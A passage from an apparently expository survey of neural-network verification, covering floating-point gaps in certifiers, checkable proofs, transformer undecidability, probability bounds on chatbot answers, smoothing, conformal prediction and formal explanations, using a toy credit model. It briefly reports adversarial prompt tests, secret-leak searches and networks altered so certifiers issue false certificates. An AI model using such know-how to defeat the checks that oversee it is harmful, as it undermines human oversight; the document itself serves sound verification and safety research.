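How often rounding matters depends partly on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds that computes with exact fractions and is formally proved sound for networks that run in real arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray also searched the certified test images for false certificates at changes of the usual size and found none.

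Murray then searched for counterexamples in versions of these networks deliberately altered to make rounding errors large. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but 24, 204 and 370 certified images now had counterexamples at the usual size, in the worst case 7.9% of those certified. A bank that trains its own network can probably treat rounding as a problem only for applicants very close to the cut-off, but it can't assume this about a network bought from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, and a proof about real numbers may miss the problem entirely.

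Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. The old certifier accepts an input if its margin is greater than K·ε, where K is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the size of the allowed change. The new one requires

margin > K·ε + D,

where D limits the effect of rounding for every input within ε. For the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the score is 0.5 above the cut-off. If both numbers can change by up to 0.2, the score can fall by at most 0.4. Rounding in single precision adds less than a millionth, in whatever order the program does the sums, so the approval is safe in the running program too.

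In Murray's tests, the extra requirement eliminated few certificates on four of the five datasets. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, but additional measurements in double precision recovered most of those. Each check takes milliseconds. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that does the checking has no such proof. The method also needs activation functions that add no rounding error, such as ReLU.

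Another option is to verify the program's code directly with tools made for ordinary software, which can detect problems that a proof about real numbers would miss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). Mathematically, its output always rises with its input. In single precision, however, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A network built from such functions could break monotonicity even if a proof over the real numbers had shown it to be monotonic.

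Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, allowing 15 minutes for each. The programs ranged from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that didn't exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Among 331 properties from the neural-network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none, although the networks had only 64 to 512 neurons. Newer versions aren't reliably better. ESBMC's 2025 version got 231 right and 10 wrong, while its 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong.

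Fixed-point arithmetic makes the problem much easier. It stores every number as a whole number of small steps, such as hundredths. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as no total gets too large to store. Rounding happens only at known points, such as after a multiplication, and has a known maximum. In hundredths, the applicant with income 50 and debt 40 scores exactly 10, and the bank approves the loan as the mathematical model requires. Jia and Rinard suggest networks of this kind as a solution, as do Szász and colleagues. The verifier has to analyse the fixed-point network rather than the original, because rounding the weights to whole steps changes the function.

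### Matching the verified file to the running program

A verifier rarely reads the code the bank runs. A developer typically trains the network in PyTorch and exports it to an ONNX file, which the verifier converts into its own format. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that each conversion can change the function without an error message. For example, some exporters run the network on one sample input and record only the operations it performs. Suppose the bank's code treats applicants with debt above 0.5 separately, and the sample applicant has debt of 0.2. The exported file then omits the separate treatment of high debt, so any proof about the file is about a different model from the one the bank runs.

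Two programs may implement the same layer with slightly different settings. For example, they may pad the edges of an image differently, or one may add a list of numbers to the rows of a table while the other adds it to the columns. The result still looks plausible, so testing and verification can both miss the mistake.

A preprocessing error can make a deployed system violate a proven property even when the proof and the network file are both correct. Suppose the bank divided incomes and debts by 100,000 during training, but the deployed service divides incomes by 200,000. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and debt of 30,000 should reach the network as (0.6, 0.3), and the earlier proof guarantees approval for that input. Instead, the network receives (0.3, 0.3) and gives a score of 0, so the bank declines the loan.

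The bank can avoid this mistake by including the scaling in the verified network. Dividing by a constant is linear, so this adds almost no work for the verifier, and it lets the bank state its properties in actual amounts of money. The reviewer should also run the same applicants through the deployed service and the verified file and compare the scores, paying extra attention to those near the cut-off. These comparisons are only tests. They catch large errors like the one above, but small differences are harder to rule out. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, the known counterexamples to 2 of 208 violated properties no longer violated them.

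TorchLean reduces the number of conversions by using a single definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, to run, train and verify it. The dimensions of every table of numbers are part of its type, so Lean rejects many mismatched layers before the network runs. But to run quickly on a GPU, TorchLean calls outside code. There is no Lean proof that this code follows the definition, so developers have to test or assume that it does.

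### Asking for a proof that another program can check

A verifier can record its reasoning in enough detail for a much simpler program to check it. The reviewer then has to trust the simple program and not the verifier. For a ReLU network, this record is a proof in the form of a tree of the cases that the verifier split the problem into. At the end of each branch, the conditions for a counterexample are linear inequalities, and the proof lists a number for each one. The checker multiplies each inequality by its number, adds the results, and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution.

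Take the property that the credit model approves everyone with income of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.4. Only the second neuron is unstable, so the proof has two branches:

- *Off.* A counterexample needs x1 − x2 < 0.1. Adding x1 ≥ 0.6 and −x2 ≥ −0.4 gives x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2, a contradiction.
- *On.* A counterexample needs 1 − 2·x2 < 0.1. Multiplying −x2 ≥ −0.4 by 2 and adding 1 gives 1 − 2·x2 ≥ 0.2, also a contradiction.

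The checker repeats this arithmetic and confirms that the two branches cover every case. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the numbers.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this kind of proof to Marabou and tested it on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than finding it. The checker rejected 77 branches because the listed numbers didn't produce a contradiction, probably from rounding in Marabou. Without the checker, nobody would have noticed these faulty steps. But the proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before recording starts, so a bug there could still lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

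Proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits on one ACAS Xu property, so a proof would have a similar number of branches, each with its own list of numbers.

The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is exposed to the same rounding problems as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It proves that the checker's central step is sound, including the use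 of Farkas' lemma. In the paper's comparison, both checkers accepted all of Marabou's proofs. A complete correctness proof and a faster checker were left for later.

TorchLean applies the same idea to linear bounds. An outside tool computes the bounds, possibly on a GPU, and a program written in Lean checks them against the network's definition. Checking is quick for very small models. For a classifier with a single linear layer, it took 0.03 milliseconds per image, and Lean confirmed that the classifier was robust on 318 of 360 test images.

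The checked methods proved far less on 30 properties of larger digit classifiers. George and colleagues report that, in Lean, intervals proved none and linear bounds with optimised slopes proved 6 in about 14 seconds. An unchecked α-CROWN program on a GPU proved 13 in about 8 seconds. TorchLean doesn't yet include the full search that α,β-CROWN uses to split hard problems into cases, so requiring a checked result currently leaves unproved many properties that unchecked programs can prove.

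Even the six checked results depend on software outside Lean's proof system. For speed, the checking program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's core can't reason about, and a Python script translated the network and property files. TorchLean also has an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, but it is extremely slow. In one experiment on a neural controller, a step that took 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model.

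Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to eventually require checkable proofs for "verified" verdicts. A bank that received such a proof would still have to trust the checker, the computer that runs it, and the translation of the bank's network and properties into the checker's format. Unlike the later seL4 proofs, TorchLean's proofs cover the network's definition in Lean but not the code that the processor runs, so the bank would still need tests to show that its GPU computes the same function.

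## What can be shown about models too large for exact proof

Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot built on a language model with billions of parameters, and wants a proof that no customer's message can make the chatbot promise a loan. Language models are transformers, and exact verifiers can so far handle only tiny transformers. Faster computers won't fully remove this limit, because for some kinds of transformer no program can answer every such question.

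### The limits of exact verification

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of the tokens' numbers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a whole text and accepts or rejects it. A verifier faces the same kind of question when it searches for a counterexample. For instance, to check that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, the verifier looks for a text that breaks this rule but that the encoder accepts.

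Whether an encoder accepts any text is undecidable for one idealised class of encoders, which means that no program answers the question correctly for all of them. The proof uses a puzzle about square tiles, with rules for which tiles can be neighbours. A text lists the tiles row by row, with one in the first row, two in the second and so on. For any set of rules, there is a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts describing a correct tiling. A program that could tell whether such an encoder accepts anything could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution of any size, and no program can do that for every set of rules.

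The proof relies on three assumptions:

- *Texts can have any length.* With a cap on length, a program can run the encoder on every possible text, so the question becomes decidable. It is still NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks, when the cap counts in full towards the size of the problem. When only its digits count (a cap of one million has seven), the question is NEXPTIME-complete, and then there is provably no method that is fast in every case.
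- *Precision can grow with the text.* The encoder needs each token's exact position to work out its row and column. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, so an encoder can't keep all the positions in a very long text apart, and one can cut pieces out without changing the verdict. The question is then decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard.
- *Attention can single out one token.* The proof uses "hardmax" attention, which puts all the weight on the tokens with the highest score. Real models use "softmax", which gives every token some weight.

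The 2024 paper left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is undecidable too, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can test polynomial equations in the number of times each token occurs, and no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

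Fixed precision helps less with models that use masks, which let each token attend only to the tokens before it (or only to those after it). *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) showed that the shortest text such a model accepts can be doubly exponentially long. Under standard assumptions, any exact method then needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can compute anything a computer can. With no limit on those steps, general questions about these models are undecidable, as they are for programs.

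A deployed chatbot has a maximum input length and a fixed precision, so only the hardness results apply to it. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied how hard it is to determine whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. A leak is easy to confirm, but for models that always answer a prompt the same way, certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some leak-free models have no short proof that they are leak-free that a computer can check quickly. Certification is fast for one restricted type of transformer, in which attention covers only short stretches of text until a single final head covers all of it. With two layers that cover all the text, certification can be hard again.

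All these results concern methods that always reach the right answer, so a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" remains possible. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, built one by improving the linear bounds on the products that attention computes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then

q·k ≤ q and q·k ≤ k,

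and any weighted average of the two limits holds as well. The verifier adjusts the weights by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. Liu's team tested it on ten classifiers with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and allowed the numbers for one word to change slightly. On six-layer models, it proved robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the best earlier method could handle. These models are still tiny compared with a chatbot's.

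*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) adds little about large models, but it shows that narrow networks can still be hard to verify when they control something over many steps. It considers a ReLU network with four neurons per layer that repeatedly receives its own output as input. Whether the network ever reaches a given region is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps. With a limit, the question is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.

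Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe decisions above a certain complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that prints a decision's description. The theorem concerns proofs that a decision both follows the policy and has complexity greater than n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed proof system can't prove the complexity claim once n is large enough. Compliance with the policy may still be provable. For example, a verifier can confirm by subtraction that an approved applicant's income exceeds their debt, however long and random the digits are. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, requires such proofs to exist.

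### Bounding the answers to one prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it picks one at random. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use these probabilities to make a precise statement about a single prompt: the probability that the model's answer passes a given check lies between a lower and an upper limit. The limits hold with certainty and not just with high confidence. The tool finds them by growing a tree of partial answers:

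1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unfinished answer, run the model once, and add a branch for each possible next token. The probability of a branch is the probability of the answer so far times that of the new token.
3. Run the check on an answer once it is complete.
4. Set the lower limit to the total probability of the answers that passed, and the upper limit to 1 minus the total for those that failed.
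5. Repeat until every open branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot "Will I get the loan?", and the check fails any answer containing the word "guaranteed". At first, answers with a total probability of 0.70 have passed, answers with a total of 0.05 have failed, and the remaining 0.25 is unresolved. The unresolved answers might all fail or all pass, so the probability of passing is in [0.70, 0.95]. The tool then resolves more answers, with another 0.20 passing and 0.01 failing. This narrows the range to [0.90, 0.94], with 0.04 unresolved. If the bank requires a probability of at least 0.9, this prompt is certified safe.

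Wadhwa and colleagues used the same threshold to test five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the upper limit was below 0.9, safe if the lower limit was at least 0.9, and open otherwise. Each task had 300 prompts that combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so high failure rates are expected. In the results below, the number before "B" gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

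| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The team compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it has seen. Repeated answers add nothing to that total, and on toxic text BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. The team also applied BEAVER to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found risks that reading the reasoning alone would have missed. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER certified that the final answer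 had more than a 10% chance of failing the check for 22% of cases with one model and 49% with the other.

The approach depends on short answers because the tree grows quickly. The experiments cut answers off at 16 or 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two, and even then between 40% and 54% of the code prompts remained unresolved. A promise in the chatbot's third sentence would be outside the guarantee. The limits also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities and to the exact prompt, so "Will I get a loan?" needs a new calculation. The check can also miss a promise that is worded differently, since an answer that says "you are certain to get it" passes the bank's test for "guaranteed".

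In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers, using the model's internal activations to guide the search. They add up the true probabilities of the harmful answers they find, which gives a sound lower limit on the probability of harm. This limit can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

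### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify local robustness for classifiers of almost any size, because it only has to run them. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p, above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of

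R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case for a shifted input. Moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and the cloud moves directly toward it, so the probability of the original class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

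In the credit model, the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 is 0.25 away from the nearest refusal, at debt 0.45. With σ = 0.1, about 99.4% of the noisy copies get approval and R is almost exactly 0.25. With σ = 0.5, many copies land far across the boundary, so p drops to about 0.62 and R is only 0.15. For an input much further from any boundary, though, more noise would give a larger radius.

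In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. It then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius computed from that limit. *LipNeXt* (2026) states that the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1% and that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies of an image, the radius at 99.9% confidence is at most about 3.2σ, and using 100,000 copies raises this only to 3.8σ.

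Researchers have recently tried to choose the noise better or remove it before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to pick the noise level σ for each input. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% relative to earlier methods that vary the noise. It took about 60% more computation to run than standard smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the errors that a denoising model leaves behind. It reports certified accuracy of 92.0% on handwritten digits at a distance of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best previous method. *LipNeXt* extends Lipschitz designs, whose certificates are certain, to a billion parameters.

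If the bank's customers change, each smoothing certificate is still valid for its own input, but fewer of the new inputs may get a useful certificate. As with any proof of local robustness, the weak point is how "near" is defined. For text, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that bell-curve noise isn't defined for tokens, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Methods for language therefore need another kind of noise. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the bank must deploy that version, with all its repeated runs, instead of the original.

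### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no claim about all inputs near a given one. It turns a model's prediction into a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a large model predicts each borrower's chance of repaying, and the bank wants lists that are right 90% of the time:

1. Take 99 past loans that played no part in training.
2. For each loan, compute a "surprise", which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what really happened.
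3. Sort the surprises and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose surprise would be at most 0.7, which means every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.3.

An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the list "repays". One with a 60% chance gets "repays or defaults", and the bank can pass that case to a loan officer.

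If the new loan comes from the same source as the other 99, its surprise is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the true outcome is on the list. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the surprise with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The list then contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, over the random draw of both the past cases and the new one. This guarantee holds for any model, however large or inaccurate, although a bad model will produce many uninformative lists that contain every outcome.

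The 90% is an average over applicants. The lists could be right for 95% of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of applicants, and for only 45% of everyone else. The guarantee also fails if new cases differ systematically from past ones, as they would in a recession. Even in stable times, the bank has repayment records only for people it approved, so its 99 loans don't represent the applicants it used to decline. With a language model, the past cases would be answers that a person or a program has marked as right or wrong, so marking errors would distort the threshold.

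### Plain sampling

The bank can also simply test the chatbot on randomly chosen conversations and count the failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 trials it is about 0.1%. The guarantee is that, if the true rate were any higher, a clean result like this would have had less than a 5% chance. Nazeri and colleagues use a formula that splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which gives 0.12% for the same data. A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

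This bound needs no access to the model's internals and works for answers of any length, but it covers only conversations drawn in the same way as the test conversations, under the same settings. In one of Nazeri's experiments, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a low temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) but gave four at a higher temperature. The bound also requires fresh trials, so it no longer applies if the bank fixes the chatbot after a failed test and then passes it on the same 3,000 conversations. If the check for failures catches only half of them, a clean result puts the true failure rate below 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

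An average leak rate is little guide to what someone searching for the worst prompt will find. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 possible prompts for each secret, so they had a complete record of the leaks. They calculated that testing a random 256 of the prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of the 30 secret-model combinations that did leak. The sampling bound still holds in those cases. A clean result on 256 prompts is good evidence that fewer than 50 of the 4,096 leak, but an attacker needs to find only one of them.

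Testing every prompt in a set this small gives an exact answer instead of a statistical bound, at least for the conditions of the test. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the overall verdict changed for one of 48 combinations.

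## Explaining one decision in a way that can be checked

An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.9 scores −0.2, and the bank declines them. If they ask why, a proof that the model is monotone or robust doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify what in this application led to the refusal. An attribution gives each input a number for its share in the score. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that force the refusal whatever the other inputs are, and a verifier can prove that they do. For this applicant, the two explanations differ on income.

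### Dividing the score between income and debt

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary over some comparison population. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

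φ(i) = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, noting how far the average score moves when i appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

Suppose the comparison population is spread evenly over the square of possible applicants. The four averages are then:

| What the bank knows | Average score |
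|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| income is 0.3 | 0 |
| debt is 0.9 | −0.4 |
| income is 0.3 and debt is 0.9 | −0.2 |

If income comes first, it leaves the average unchanged, and debt then lowers it by 0.2. If debt comes first, it lowers the average by 0.4, and income then raises it by 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives +0.1 for income and −0.3 for debt, which add up to −0.2, the difference between this applicant's score and the population's average.

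A low income counts in the applicant's favour because of the flaw found earlier. In the top triangle the score is 1 − x1 − x2, so it falls as income rises. People with debt 0.9 score −0.4 on average, and this applicant scores higher because their income is low. The attribution is correct about the score, and a developer who saw it might find the flaw. But the applicant would probably conclude that their low income had helped their chances, when no level of income would have got them the loan.

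The numbers also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with and whether it explains the score or the decision. If the comparison is with a single approved applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, income gets 0 and debt gets −0.8. If the bank uses the even population again but attributes the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, income gets −0.05 and debt gets −0.25. Income's share can therefore be positive, zero or negative, and each figure is correct for the comparison that produced it.

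A model with 30 features has over a billion sets S of features, so practical tools estimate Shapley values. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

Another tool, LIME (2016), creates random variations of the applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the closest variations. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Near this applicant the score is exactly 1 − x1 − x2, so LIME would report a slope of −1 for both income and debt. If the bank applied LIME to the decision instead of the score, both slopes would be 0, because the bank declines everyone nearby. Neither tool proves anything about applicants it hasn't sampled.

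### Reasons that force the decision

A set X of features is sufficient for the decision on applicant a if

d(x) = d(a) for every x with x_i = a_i for all i in X.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, from which no feature can be dropped. Each minimal set gives a rule that holds without exception.

The declined applicant has an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.9. If debt stays at 0.9 and income varies, the highest score is 0, reached at any income of 0.1 or less, so the bank declines everyone with this debt. At an income of 0.3, however, the bank approves an applicant with no debt, whose score is 0.3. Debt alone is therefore the reason for the refusal, and the rule is "if debt is 0.9, decline".

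With more features, a program can find a minimal reason by deletion, a standard procedure that *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes:

1. Start with every feature fixed at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and ask a verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

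Each turn makes one call to the verifier, which uses the usual bounds and case splits. This applicant requires two calls. When income can vary, the verifier proves that the applicant is still refused. When debt can vary too, it finds a counterexample, such as an applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, so debt stays fixed. If the verifier returned "unknown", the program would have to keep that feature fixed. The explanation would still be sufficient but might not be minimal.

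Some decisions have several minimal reasons. For an applicant with income 0.05 and debt 0.9, either value alone is enough for the loan to be refused. Even with no debt, for example, they would score only 0.05. The deletion procedure returns whichever feature it tries to free last, so the bank could truthfully give this applicant either "your debt" or "your income" as the reason.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the decision. At income 0.3, debt must fall to 0.2, and a verifier can prove that no smaller reduction is enough. The bank should be careful about promising that 0.2 will be enough, though, because rounding in an ordinary program would leave the new score just below the cut-off. Other changes also work, such as reducing debt to 0.45 while raising income to 0.55, and the bank has to judge which is more realistic.

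*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) explains that a counterfactual must change at least one feature from every sufficient reason to reverse a decision. The decision for the applicant with income 0.05 has two separate sufficient reasons, so reversing it requires changing both income and debt. Ontology reasoners can also trace a conclusion to a minimal set of statements, called a justification, which the next section covers.

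### Do Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an irrelevant feature should get no credit or blame. By this definition, income is irrelevant to the refusal above, yet its Shapley value was +0.10 for the score and −0.05 for the decision.

In their main example, which has four yes/no features, a feature that makes no difference to the decision gets the largest Shapley value. In the bank's terms, suppose the bank sends an application for manual review when the customer is new and exactly one of three warning signs is present. It automatically approves applications with no signs and automatically declines those with two or more, and existing customers never go to review. A new customer applies with no warning signs, so there is no review. The only minimal reason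 for that decision is the absence of all three signs, because an existing customer without them would not go to review either. But being new has a Shapley value of +0.17, and the absence of each sign has −0.12.

This is because the Shapley value averages over combinations of features. Reviews follow from 3 of all 16 combinations and from 3 of the 8 for new customers. Being new therefore doubles the chance of a review for someone whose warning signs are unknown, and the Shapley value includes this effect even though this customer's signs are known.

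Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value for at least one input. Counted over all pairs of a function and an input, the shares are about 10% and 0.2%. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that don't resemble the models a bank would train, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen with a real credit model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes/no variables.

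*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to classifiers with more than two classes. One example has three yes/no features and classes numbered 0 to 3. For the input being explained, one feature alone determines the class, but the Shapley formula gives that feature −0.04 and the two irrelevant ones −0.17 and −0.29. This example is less convincing because the formula averages the class numbers as if they were quantities, which makes no sense when they are only labels.

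Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that reverses the decision. Someone who wants a different outcome therefore never needs to change an irrelevant feature, and a high Shapley value on such a feature could mislead them. With this result, Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance, so a disagreement between the two proves nothing.

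This is a strong argument against giving applicants Shapley values as reasons, but it doesn't support the broader claim in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that every tool based on them is "fundamentally flawed". The +0.10 for income pointed to a real fault in the credit model, which the sufficient reason would not have shown. Relevance also has no degrees, so for the approved applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the bank learns that both features are relevant but not which mattered more. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes another measure of importance that respects relevance, but Marques-Silva and Huang later wrote that its relation to Shapley values was unclear.

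They also report that SHAP's estimates had little or no correlation with the exact Shapley values in their experiments. A bank that uses SHAP should at least compare its estimates with the exact values on a model small enough to allow this.

### How far formal explanations scale

For images, researchers usually weaken the definition by letting the free pixels vary only within ε of their original values, which makes verification easier. The choice of ε then affects the explanation. If the declined applicant's figures could move by only 0.1, debt would stay at 0.8 or more and the bank would decline the applicant in every case. The minimal reason would be the empty set, which explains nothing. A bank would probably want to let each free feature vary over its full range.

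VeriX and its successor VeriX+ find reasons of this weaker kind. VeriX frees one pixel at a time, while VeriX+ tries to free whole batches and splits a batch in half when that fails. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, combined the two strategies in a tool called FaVeX. It also reuses case splits from earlier calls and starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising point of the last one. These are average times per image of a handwritten digit, with the same verifier throughout:

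| ReLU neurons | ε | One at a time, as in VeriX | In batches, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX | Pixels in the reason, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s | 71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s | 83 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s | 255 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s | 457 |

The last row is an average over only three images. (The neuron counts for the two larger networks are for slightly larger colour images.)

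On the larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. Under the usual definition, a pixel it can't decide joins the reason and stays fixed, and fixing so many pixels makes later searches for counterexamples harder. For the largest network, the process took about four hours per image, and the verifier found no counterexamples.

De Palma's team therefore lists undecided pixels separately and lets them vary in later calls. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, about 207 led to a counterexample when freed and about 249 were undecided. Fixing all 457 provably preserves the answer, but fixing only the 207 might not. The 457 pixels are more than half of the image, which makes them a poor explanation, and for small colour photographs the share was over 70%.

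*FAME* replaces the exact verifier with fast linear bounds, which it also uses to free several features at once. Checking each feature separately isn't enough for this. For the applicant with income 0.05 and debt 0.9, freeing either income or debt alone can't change the refusal, but freeing both can. FAME computes a linear bound on how far a wrong class's score could exceed the predicted class's, in which each pixel has its own worst-case contribution. It adds up the smallest contributions, stopping before they use up the margin, and frees those pixels together. It then recomputes the bounds on the smaller problem and tries to free more.

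For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image and kept 322 features on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and kept 338. On a simpler traffic-sign network, FAME was again faster but kept more features than VeriX+, 333 against 313.

FAME's largest test used a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full procedure, even though this adds a stage that can only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different images. By either average, the reason still includes more than half of the photograph.

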